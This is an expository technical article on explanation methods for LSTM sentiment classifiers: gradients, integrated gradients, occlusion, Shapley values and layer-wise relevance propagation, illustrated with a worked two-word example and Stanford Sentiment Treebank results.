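# Explaining recurrent neural network predictions in sentiment analysis

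## The recurrent sentiment classifier and what a word score means

Sentiment analysis is the task of sorting text by the opinion it expresses, for example whether a film review is favourable. Many classifiers treat a text as a bag of words, which means they use the words that occur but ignore their order. This can work well on long documents, where a few strong words such as "awesome" are enough to identify the opinion. Single sentences are harder, and Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) noted in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* that accuracy on them had not passed 80% for several years, even when the only labels were "positive" and "negative". One reason is negation, since "not" changes how a word such as "good" affects the sentiment of the sentence.

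A recurrent neural network (RNN) takes word order into account. It processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each word to the next. After the last word, it turns the hidden state into one score per sentiment class. These scores don't show which words led to a prediction such as "very negative". Explanation methods try to show this by giving each word a number for its contribution to the score.

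Word scores can reveal when a classifier is right for the wrong reason. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) mention a case from image recognition, where an explanation method exposed a classifier's reliance on a copyright tag that happened to appear in pictures of horses. A sentiment classifier could similarly rely on an actor's name. They rank the LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, as the best performer in speech and language processing, but transformers, which process the words of a text in parallel, have since replaced it in most of this work.

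### From words to a score

A network computes with numbers, so the first step replaces each word with a word vector (or embedding), a list of numbers that stands for that word. Write $x_t$ for the vector at time step $t$, where a time step is one position in the sentence. The simplest recurrent network then computes

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + V x_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state and training has fixed the matrices $W$ and $V$. Each new hidden state mixes the old one with the current word, and the last one, $h_T$, stands for the whole sentence of $T$ words. Since every step transforms the entire hidden state again, the trace of early words tends to fade.

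Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, proposed a network that holds on to information for longer. Their long short-term memory (LSTM) network has a second store, the memory cell $c_t$, and controls access to it with gates. Six equations define the version now in common use:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
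o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g) && \text{signal}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the biases $b$ come from training, and $h_0$ and $c_0$ are zero.

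The signal $g_t$ is the new content from the current word, and it can be positive or negative. The input gate sets how much of it enters the cell. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state is kept, from none at 0 to all at 1. The output gate sets how much of the cell reaches the hidden state. According to IEEE's *Long Short Term Memory*, the 1997 design had no forget gate, and Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added it in 2000 so that the network could clear its cell between sequences.

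Each step computes three products, each of which multiplies a signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that lets part of the signal through. The signal is the new material in $i_t \odot g_t$, the old cell state in $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, and the squashed content of the cell in $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$.

These products make it hard to isolate a single word's effect. As Arras and colleagues point out, a forget gate can later erase what the cell stored, and an output gate can hide stored content for many steps and then release it. The gates also depend on $h_{t-1}$, so an early word can change how much of a later word enters the cell.

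After the last word, a linear output layer turns the hidden state into scores. For class $c$ the score is

$$f_c(x) = w_c^{\top} h_T + b_c$$

with one weight vector $w_c$ and one bias $b_c$ per class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum over all classes. In what follows "score" means $f_c(x)$, the value before this conversion. The difference matters because a probability also depends on the scores of the other classes: the probability of "negative" can rise while its score stays put, if the score of "neutral" falls.

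A bidirectional LSTM consists of two LSTMs with separate weights. The forward LSTM reads the sentence in its original order, the backward LSTM reads it in reverse, and the output layer receives their concatenated final hidden states. Because that layer is linear, the score is the sum of a contribution from each LSTM and the bias. The first word of the sentence is the forward LSTM's oldest input and the backward LSTM's most recent.

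A related design, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), comes from *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014). It has only two gates. One can make the unit ignore its previous state, and the other sets how much of that state carries over. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) explains that the GRU has no separate memory cell. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014) found that GRU and LSTM both beat the plain recurrent unit on music and speech data, but neither was clearly better than the other.

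### The film reviews and the classifier

Much of the evidence on explaining recurrent sentiment classifiers comes from one dataset and one trained network. The dataset is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which Socher and colleagues built from excerpts of film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes. A parser split its 11,855 sentences into grammatical phrases, down to single words, which gave 215,154 distinct phrases.

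Three people rated each phrase by moving a slider with 25 positions. They saw the phrases in random order so that the surrounding text could not influence their ratings. Raters mostly stopped at one of a few marked positions, so the dataset uses five classes: very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive. The standard split has 8,544 sentences for training, 1,101 for development and 2,210 for testing. A two-class version drops the neutral sentences, which make up about a fifth of the data.

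Labels on phrases are unusual, and they are useful here because they show how readers rate "good" alone, "not good", and the whole sentence containing them. Short phrases are mostly neutral, and strong sentiment tends to build up only as phrases get longer.

The network comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. They trained three recurrent classifiers on phrases and full sentences from SST and reported the best results for a bidirectional LSTM, which classified 48.8% of sentences correctly with five classes and 87.8% with two. It has 60-dimensional word vectors and a hidden layer of 60 units. They released a trained model, and Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, measured its accuracy at 46.3% and 82.9%. These lower figures are the relevant ones for later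 experiments, which reuse the released model.

The classifier is fairly weak. With five classes, it gets more than half of the test sentences wrong. With two classes, it is hardly better than word counting. In tests by Socher and colleagues, a simple statistical classifier that uses only single words scored 81.8%, and a variant that uses pairs of neighbouring words scored 83.1%. A strange score for a word may therefore mean either that the explanation method failed or that it correctly reflects the network's poor handling of the word, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

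### A two-word example

The methods can be compared on an example small enough to work out by hand. The text is two words long, "charming" and then "tedious". The network is an LSTM with a single memory cell, so every vector in the equations above, except the word vectors, is a single number. All biases are zero, and the gates and the signal depend only on the current word. The example omits the output gate and the final $\tanh$ and uses the final cell state $c_2$ as the score for the class "positive", so a negative value is evidence against that class.

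| Input | Forget gate | Input gate | Signal | Cell state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "charming" | no effect (the cell is empty) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| "tedious" | 0.25 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.62 |
| a zeroed word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | half of what it was |

"Charming" puts 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 into the empty cell. At the second step the forget gate keeps a quarter of this, 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10, while "tedious" adds 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.72. Hence

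$$c_2 = f_2 c_1 + i_2 g_2 = 0.10 - 0.72 = -0.62.$$

"Tedious" therefore lowers the score in two ways. It adds −0.72 directly, and through the forget gate it shrinks what is left of "charming" from 0.40 to 0.10, which lowers the score by another 0.30. The sum has no separate term for this second reduction, because it is contained in the product $f_2 c_1$, where $f_2$ comes from "tedious" and $c_1$ from "charming".

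The table includes the last row because some methods remove a word by replacing its vector with zeros. With zero biases, a zero vector gives a signal of $\tanh(0) = 0$ and gates of $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The word then adds nothing to the cell but still halves its previous contents, which deleting the word would not do.

The example is simpler than a real LSTM. In a real LSTM, "charming" would also feed into the gates and the signal of the second step through $h_1$, so the −0.72 would not come from "tedious" alone.

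### Relevance, target class and conservation

A word's relevance is the number that an explanation method assigns to it for a target class, the class whose score is being explained. The target need not be the class that the network predicted. If the network labelled a review negative, one can still ask which words supported "very positive", and a word's relevance for that class will usually differ from its relevance for "negative". In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) recommend using the predicted class to understand a single decision, because the model is most confident about that class. Experiments that test explanation methods often use the true class instead.

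Some methods give each word a signed relevance score, which is positive if the word supports the target class and negative if it counts against it. When Arras and colleagues took "very negative" as the target in their 2017 experiments, a signed method gave positive relevance to "waste" and "horrible" and negative relevance to "funny" and "romantic". Other methods return only positive scores. These can rank words by importance, but "funny" and "horrible" may then get similar scores, with no indication of which one supports the target class.

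Most methods first produce a relevance for every entry of every word vector, which means 60 numbers per word in the classifier of Li and colleagues. A single entry has no meaning that a reader would recognise, so the usual practice is to add them up:

$$R_t = \sum_{d=1}^{D} R_{t,d}$$

where $R_{t,d}$ is the relevance of entry $d$ in the vector of word $t$, and $D$ is the number of entries. The sum is convenient, but it hides something. A word with large positive and large negative entries can end up near zero and look as if it had played no part.

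Conservation is the property that the relevances of all words add up to the score:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t = f_c(x).$$

Arras and colleagues compare the conservation of relevance to Kirchhoff's law for electric current, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. When relevance is conserved, one can read each word's relevance as its share of the score. In practice this holds only approximately, because the biases also contribute to the score and belong to no word. A method can leave the biases' contribution unassigned, or spread it over the inputs so that the relevances add up to the score.

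Conservation fixes the sum of the word scores, but not how that sum is divided between the words. In the two-word example, one could give "charming" the 0.10 that survives and "tedious" its −0.72. One could also give "charming" the full 0.40 that it put in and subtract the 0.30 that "tedious" removed from the score for "tedious", which makes −1.02. Both pairs add up to −0.62, so checking the total can't determine which word should be held responsible for the forget gate's effect.

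### Sensitivity, contribution and change

"How important was this word?" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement between methods comes from their measuring different ones.

1. What is the output sensitive to? This asks how far the score would move if the word's vector changed by a tiny amount.
2. What contributed to the output? This asks how much of the score that the network actually produced is due to the word.
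3. What would change the output? This asks what the score would be if the word were missing or different.

In a purely additive model, a word's sensitivity, its contribution, and the change in score when its value is set to zero are easy to relate. Suppose a word adds 2 × 0.3 to the score, where 2 is a learned weight and 0.3 is the word's value. The sensitivity is 2. The contribution is 0.6, which is also how much the score falls when the value is set to zero. Sensitivity is a different quantity even in this model, because a word with a value of zero would contribute nothing but still have a sensitivity of 2.

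When word values are multiplied, a word's contribution to the score no longer matches the change caused by removing it. If the score is the product of two word values, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, setting either value to zero reduces the score to zero. Each word therefore has an effect of 0.4, and the two effects add up to 0.8, twice the score. Both figures correctly describe the effect of removing a word, but they cannot both be shares of the score. This mismatch is normal in an LSTM because it multiplies at every step.

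Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Occlusion measures the effect of one particular change, replacing a word's vector with zeros. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network, and contextual decomposition (CD), which tracks a chosen phrase forwards through it, are meant to measure how much a word or phrase contributes to the score. The totals therefore differ. In the comparison by Osman, Arras and colleagues, the relevances from LRP and CD redistribute the score, while squared gradients add up to the squared length of the gradient. The comparison gives no total for occlusion.

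### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can look convincing even if the method that produced it measures the right thing badly. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation that highlights "tedious" in a negative review is plausible to anyone who reads English, but it would be unfaithful if the network had relied on the length of the sentence.

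The worst kind of explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also describe an imaginary system to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The system highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

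From this they conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness. People cannot know whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. The test cannot rely on human labels either, since a good method must also be able to explain wrong predictions. This rule is awkward for sentiment, because people have firm opinions about which words in a review matter, and SST even records such opinions phrase by phrase. Agreement with those opinions is evidence only that an explanation is plausible.

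Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input where the two diverge. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given task and kind of input, and suggest that a method might be faithful enough for film-review sentiment but not for question answering.

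One weakness of a list of word scores is that it rests on what they call the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They do not endorse the assumption, and the two-word example violates it, since what "charming" contributes to the final score depends on the forget gate that "tedious" sets. Any method that returns one number per word has to account for that dependence in one or more of the scores.

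## Scores from gradients and from removing words

Some explanation methods only need to run the network and differentiate its output, so they apply to an LSTM without special treatment of its gates. Gradient methods measure how the score responds to small changes in a word's vector, while removal methods take the word out and run the network again.

### Squared gradients

The gradient of the score with respect to a word vector has one partial derivative per entry, the rate at which the score changes when that entry changes. Sensitivity analysis squares these derivatives and adds them up for each word:

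$$R_t = \sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_{t,d}}(x)\right)^2 = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} f_c(x) \rVert^2$$

Sensitivity analysis takes very little compute because backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains the network, computes the derivatives for every word in one forward and one backward pass.

The squared partial derivatives are never negative, and they add up to the squared length of the gradient, so even a sentence with a score of zero can have large relevances.

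In the SST heatmaps that Arras and colleagues published in 2017, sensitivity analysis gave "thrilling" and "must-see" fairly high relevance for the class "very negative". They also ranked all words in the test sentences by their relevance for "very positive". The top ten included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", while the bottom ten were mostly function words such as "into" and "that". The method therefore distinguished content words from function words, but not praise from criticism. Changing "must-see" may well change the "very negative" score, so its relevance isn't necessarily an error, but a reader would be mistaken to take it as evidence that the word supports that class.

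In the two-word example both "charming" and "tedious" would get positive relevance. The exact values depend on weights that the example leaves open.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying the gradient by the word vector restores the sign:

$$R_t = \nabla_{x_t} f_c(x)^{\top} x_t$$

The amount of computation is the same as before. The product is a first-order estimate of how much the score would fall if the word's vector shrank to zero. It uses the slope at the actual input and assumes the slope stays constant as the vector shrinks. For a linear network without biases, the estimate is exact and the relevances add up to the score.

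An LSTM is not linear. Its sigmoid and $\tanh$ functions saturate, or flatten out, when their inputs are far from zero. If a word pushes a gate from 0.5 to 0.99, the gate's slope at 0.99 is almost zero, so gradient times input gives the word only a small score for that change.

The two-word example shows this in numbers. Because its biases are zero, each gate or signal contributes its slope times its input before squashing. A sigmoid with output $s$ has slope $s(1-s)$, and a $\tanh$ with output $g$ has slope $1-g^2$. "Tedious" affects the score in three ways:

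- Its signal of −0.8 has slope 0.36 and input −1.10. Multiplied by the input gate of 0.9, this gives −0.36.
- Its input gate of 0.9 has slope 0.09 and input 2.20. Multiplied by the signal of −0.8, this gives −0.16.
- Its forget gate of 0.25 has slope 0.19 and input −1.10. Multiplied by the old cell state of 0.40, this gives −0.08.

The total for "tedious" is −0.60. The first two items add up to about −0.51, although the word put −0.72 into the cell, because the signal and the input gate are both on the flat part of their curves. The same calculation gives "charming" 0.11, slightly more than the 0.10 that survives in the cell. The two scores add up to −0.49 instead of −0.62, and nearly all of the gap comes from saturation at "tedious".

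Some experiments differentiate the probability instead of the score, which adds another source of saturation. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) did this for its gradient baseline. With two classes and a predicted probability $P$, the softmax multiplies every gradient by $P(1-P)$. This factor is 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5 but about 0.01 when $P$ is 0.99. The ranking of words within a review stays the same, but a strong word in a confidently classified review can score lower than a weak word in one classified less confidently.

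### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the saturation problem with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ no credit for raising the output.

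Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$R_t = (x_t - x'_t)^{\top} \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t} f_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable case with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output.

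This holds in general and has the name completeness:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t = f_c(x) - f_c(x')$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the score changes at a rate that is a sum of one term per word, so adding up the terms along the whole line gives the total change. Completeness is the same as conservation only if the score at the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline with an output near zero. If the scores are probabilities, no baseline can meet this condition for all five sentiment classes, because the probabilities add up to 1.

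In the two-word example, a baseline of zero vectors has a score of exactly zero. Integrated gradients gives "charming" 0.14 and "tedious" −0.76, which add up to −0.62. "Charming" gets more than the surviving 0.10 because the forget gate stays above 0.25 for most of the path from the baseline to the input, so more of the memory gets through.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps, each of which requires its own gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. For an LSTM translation system they needed 100 to 1,000, which they attributed to how nonlinear the network is. Users can check the total and add steps if the error is too large.

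The method also has a theoretical argument in its favour. Among methods that integrate gradients along a path, only the one that uses a straight line always gives equal relevance to two inputs that have equal values and play interchangeable roles in the function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms single out this method, but that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms also don't determine the baseline, which is hard to choose for text.

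For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, which is a valid input that shows nothing. Text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues use zero vectors and acknowledge that these do not correspond to any valid text. They justify the choice by observing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a word's vector approaches zero as the word becomes less important. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists three alternatives: the vector of a mask token, the vector of a padding token, and the average of all word vectors. A mask token is a placeholder that some language models are trained to treat as a missing word, and padding extends short texts to a common length.

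When Murdoch and colleagues applied the method to LSTMs trained on SST and on Yelp reviews, they got reasonable values only after long experimentation and correspondence with the method's inventors. They settled on a row of full stops as the baseline and divided the scores for each review by their standard deviation, a step that earlier papers had not mentioned. Numerical problems still made the output unusable for roughly 6% of the Yelp samples, which they left out.

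A drawback of the rescaling is that the word scores of a review no longer add up to the change in output. The scores still correlated better than gradient times input with the weights of a word-counting classifier (0.72 against 0.38 on SST, and 0.47 against 0.34 on Yelp). Arras and colleagues object to this comparison because a word-counting classifier ignores the order and context that an LSTM can use. A high correlation shows that the scores resemble typical word sentiment, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

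### Integration paths made for text

A straight line from a baseline to the vector for "good" runs mostly through points that belong to no word, which the network never received in training. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) bends the path so that it passes near real words. Starting from the word being explained, the algorithm picks an anchor word from its nearest neighbours, then adjusts the anchor's entries so that each lies between its value in the word and its value in the baseline. It repeats this from the anchor until it has enough points. Completeness still holds, because it doesn't depend on the path being straight.

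They tested the method on BERT and two related transformer models for sentiment, using the padding token as the baseline, and it beat ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, repeated the comparison with a mask token as the baseline, and ordinary integrated gradients did better, so the baseline seems to have mattered more than the shape of the path.

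Enguehard's own method addresses a different problem. Ordinary integrated gradients moves all words at once, so the intermediate inputs are sentences made entirely of half-words, whose meaning may have little to do with the original. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time and leaves the others as they are. Each word then has its own baseline, the original sentence with that word masked, and its own version of completeness:

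$$\sum_{d=1}^{D} R_{t,d} = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ with word } t \text{ masked})$$

The right-hand side is the change in output when a mask replaces the word. Apart from numerical integration error and a final normalisation, the method therefore gives each word the same score as occlusion with a mask token. The integral still divides that score among the entries of the word vector, but if only scores per word are needed, it adds unnecessary computation by requiring a full set of integration steps for each word. The similarity to occlusion also explains part of the method's success, because Enguehard evaluated it mostly by masking the highest-scoring words and measuring the change in prediction, a test that favours scores obtained by masking.

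*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), a more recent variant with a bent path, divides the word scores by their overall size, so they no longer add up to a change in output. For large language models, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrating from a zero baseline gave worse explanations than the plain gradient method it extended and took much more computation. None of these tests used a recurrent sentiment classifier, so they show what can go wrong with a path through word space, but not how often it goes wrong in an LSTM.

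### Occlusion and omission

Occlusion, which zeroes a word's vector, can record the change in the score or in the probability:

$$R_t = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{|x_t=0}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad R_t = P_c(x) - P_c(x_{|x_t=0})$$

Either version needs one extra run of the network per word. Each run takes time proportional to the length of the sentence, so the total time grows with the square of the length. This can be a problem for long documents, but not for sentences from film reviews.

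A class's probability depends on the scores of all the classes, so the change in probability when a word is removed reflects the word's effect on the decision. But this measure can miss important words, because a probability close to 1 barely changes when one word is removed. If a review contains two strongly negative words and either would be enough for a negative prediction, removing one changes the probability little, and both may look unimportant.

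In the two-word example, zeroing "charming" leaves the cell empty when the network reads "tedious", and the score becomes −0.72. The relevance of "charming" is −0.62 − (−0.72) = 0.10. Zeroing "tedious" leaves the 0.40 from "charming", which the neutral forget gate halves, so the score becomes 0.20 and the relevance of "tedious" is −0.62 − 0.20 = −0.82. The two relevances add up to −0.72, which is 0.10 below the original score of −0.62.

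The excess of −0.10 is an interaction, a part of the score that the two words produce jointly. When the second word is zeroed, 0.20 from "charming" remains, but when the second word is "tedious", only 0.10 remains. This loss of 0.10 requires both words, because "charming" fills the memory and "tedious" erases part of it. Removing either word prevents the loss, so occlusion counts it in the scores of both words.

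Omission deletes the word and joins the remaining text. Without "tedious", the text is just "charming", which scores 0.40, so "tedious" gets −0.62 − 0.40 = −1.02. "Charming" still gets 0.10. The sum, −0.92, is even further from the score of −0.62, because omission compares "tedious" with having no second step. The interaction is the full 0.30 that the forget gate removed.

Arras and colleagues leave omission out of their 2019 comparison because it did worse than occlusion in an experiment they cite on grammatical agreement. However, when they deleted words to test explanations of sentiment, removing the words and zeroing them had similar effects on accuracy.

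### Erasure on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used occlusion to compare three networks trained on SST. A plain recurrent network classified 45.3% of sentences correctly with five classes, an LSTM 50.1% and a bidirectional LSTM 52.6%. For each word they measured how much its erasure changed the loss on the correct label, $S = -\log P$, relative to the original loss:

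$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E_w|}\sum_{e \in E_w} \frac{S(e \text{ without } w) - S(e)}{S(e)}$$

Here $E_w$ is the set of test examples that contain the word. The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, but its reported scores, like the ones defined here, are positive for words whose erasure hurts the prediction.

All three networks depended most on words with strong sentiment, and the LSTMs far more than the plain network:

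| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Plain recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| "greatest" | 9.5 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| "worst" | 7.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| "hated" | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| "disaster" | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |
| "love" | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The paper suggests that gates make LSTMs better at focusing on such words. In one example, an exclamation mark was also important in the LSTMs but not in the plain network. But dividing by $S(e)$ makes the scores harder to compare across networks. When a network is confident and correct, $S(e)$ is close to zero, so even a modest change in loss produces a large score. "Masterpiece" scores 104 in the bidirectional LSTM and 3.3 in the plain network, and some of that difference may come from confidence rather than from reliance on the word.

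Negative scores proved useful for finding errors. They mean that the network does better on the correct label without the word. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the lowest possible score is −1, and the −0.90 for "revelatory" in one review means that erasing it removed 90% of the loss. Li and colleagues sorted the worst cases for the bidirectional LSTM into four patterns:

- The word describes the film's story or subject and not its quality, such as the "shame" that a film evokes among its characters.
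- The context reverses the word's usual sentiment, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".
- The word describes something that didn't happen, or the sentence is ironic, as in "i should be enjoying this".
- The word belongs to a concession, as in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams".

These findings depend on using the correct label as the target. If the predicted label were the target, the same effect could appear as "revelatory" strongly supporting a wrong prediction.

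They also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. Trying every combination is too slow except for short texts, so they trained a second network to keep or remove each word. The network received a reward of $1/|D|$ when removing a set $D$ of words changed the label, and a penalty for scattered deletions favored removing whole phrases.

The test used hotel reviews with separate ratings for value, rooms, service and location. To change a rating, the method usually had to remove more words from a bidirectional LSTM's input than from that of a memory network, an architecture with attention. For the LSTM, it sometimes deleted passages about other aspects of the hotel. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory network is the better model. This is consistent with the LSTM's low accuracy on room ratings, which was only 29.8%, against 42.0% for a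 simple classifier based on single words. The LSTM's longer and less relevant explanations may therefore accurately reflect how a poor classifier makes its predictions.

### Shapley values

Occlusion removes each word from the full sentence only, which is why it counts interactions more than once. Shapley values, which come from the theory of dividing costs and gains among participants, average over all the contexts in which a word could arrive. Start with every word removed and put the words back one by one in some order. Each word's gain is the change in score when it returns, and the gains in any one order add up to the full change. The Shapley value is the average gain over all orders. An equivalent formula runs over the subsets $A$ of the other words:

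$$R_t = \sum_{A \subseteq \{1,\dots,T\} \setminus \{t\}} \frac{|A|!\,(T-|A|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f_c(A \cup \{t\}) - f_c(A)\big]$$

where $f_c(A)$ is the score when only the words in $A$ are present. The values add up to the difference between the full score and the score with all words removed.

Two words can be restored in only two orders. Restoring "charming" first raises the score from 0 to 0.20, and restoring it second raises the score from −0.72 to −0.62. Its Shapley value is the average of 0.20 and 0.10, which is 0.15. For "tedious" the changes are −0.72 and −0.82, which average −0.77. The two Shapley values sum to −0.62, the score with both words present, because each includes half of the −0.10 interaction. Omitting words instead of zeroing them gives Shapley values of 0.25 and −0.87.

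| Method | "charming" | "tedious" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.11 | −0.60 | −0.49 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.14 | −0.76 | −0.62 |
| Occlusion | 0.10 | −0.82 | −0.72 |
| Omission | 0.10 | −1.02 | −0.92 |
| Shapley values, zeroed words | 0.15 | −0.77 | −0.62 |
| Shapley values, omitted words | 0.25 | −0.87 | −0.62 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values computed by zeroing words nearly agree here, but they can differ widely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ the whole output of 1, because $x_1$ is always the smaller input along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values give each input one half, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results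 "somewhat subjective".

The main obstacle to using Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. A 20-word sentence has about a million subsets of words, and the network must be run on each one. Averaging over a random sample of orders takes fewer runs, but each order still requires one run per word, and the result varies with the sample.

### Sentences with a hole in them

Zeroed words don't occur in training, so when zeroing a word changes the score, the cause may be the loss of the word or the unusual input that replaced it. This is the out-of-distribution objection, and it applies even to the two-word example. There, the zero vector halves the cell state. This halving has nothing to do with "tedious", but it affects the word's score of −0.82. In a trained LSTM with biases, the biases and the previous hidden state determine the gate values at a zeroed word.

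Arras and colleagues suspect that this effect made occlusion fail on an artificial task in which an LSTM had to subtract one number in a sequence from another. The network had always received two relevant numbers during training, and occlusion removed one of them.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that when words are removed from an input, the network's random initial weights and prior influence the explanation in unintended ways. Two networks could agree on every real review but respond differently to a review with a word missing, because training did not make them agree on such inputs. Their word scores would then differ for reasons that have little to do with how either network processes real reviews. The paper also compares five ways of removing parts of an input and finds that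 some produce stranger inputs than others.

The objection applies to some methods more than others. Squared gradients and gradient times input avoid it because they evaluate the network only at the real sentence, but they therefore capture only how the network behaves very close to that sentence. Occlusion removes one word at a time. Shapley values are more exposed, because on average about half of the other words are missing when a word is added back. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this as a possible source of errors, though the intermediate points of their own method are not real sentences either.

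One remedy is to train the network with a token that stands for a missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the baseline for integrated gradients because its model was trained on text in which that token often replaced words. It contrasts this with models trained only to predict the next word, which do not learn to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information. Enguehard adds that an untrained padding vector could happen to lie close to the vector of a word with a specific meaning. A sentiment LSTM trained only on reviews has no mask token either. One could retrain it with randomly masked words, but the explanations would then describe the retrained network, not the original.

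Omitting a word avoids artificial vectors. If the network was trained on SST's labelled phrases, its training data included many fragments, so an input like "good" without "not" is not unusual. But removing "not" also reverses the meaning, so the change in score measures the effect of "not" on "good" as much as what "not" contributes by itself.

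## Relevance propagation backwards through the gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the network's score for a sentence and works backwards, dividing the score among the units of each layer until it reaches the words. It runs the network only on the original sentence, so it avoids the artificial inputs that removal methods create. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for feed-forward networks, such as those that recognise images. An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, which the original rules did not cover. Arras and colleagues added a rule for these products in 2017, and other groups used different ones. The choice of rule determines whether a word gets any credit for opening or closing a gate.

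### Dividing a sum

Most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums. A unit $j$ has the value

$$z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

where the $z_i$ are the values of the units below it, the $w_{ij}$ are weights and $b_j$ is a bias. Suppose unit $j$ has already received the relevance $R_j$. The epsilon rule passes this relevance down in proportion to what each lower unit added to the sum:

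$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The rule sums over $j$ because a lower unit usually feeds several upper units and receives a share of the relevance from each. The small positive number $\epsilon$, called the stabiliser, keeps the denominator away from zero.

For example, suppose a unit has the value 2, made up of 3 from one input, −1.5 from another and 0.5 from the bias. If its relevance is 1 and $\epsilon$ is negligible, the inputs receive 1.5 and −0.75. The first input receives more than the unit's total relevance because the second input's negative contribution lowers the unit's value.

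The remaining 0.25 belongs to the bias. Arras and colleagues treat a bias as an extra unit with the constant value 1. It receives a share of the relevance like any other unit, but it has no units below it, so its share never reaches a word.

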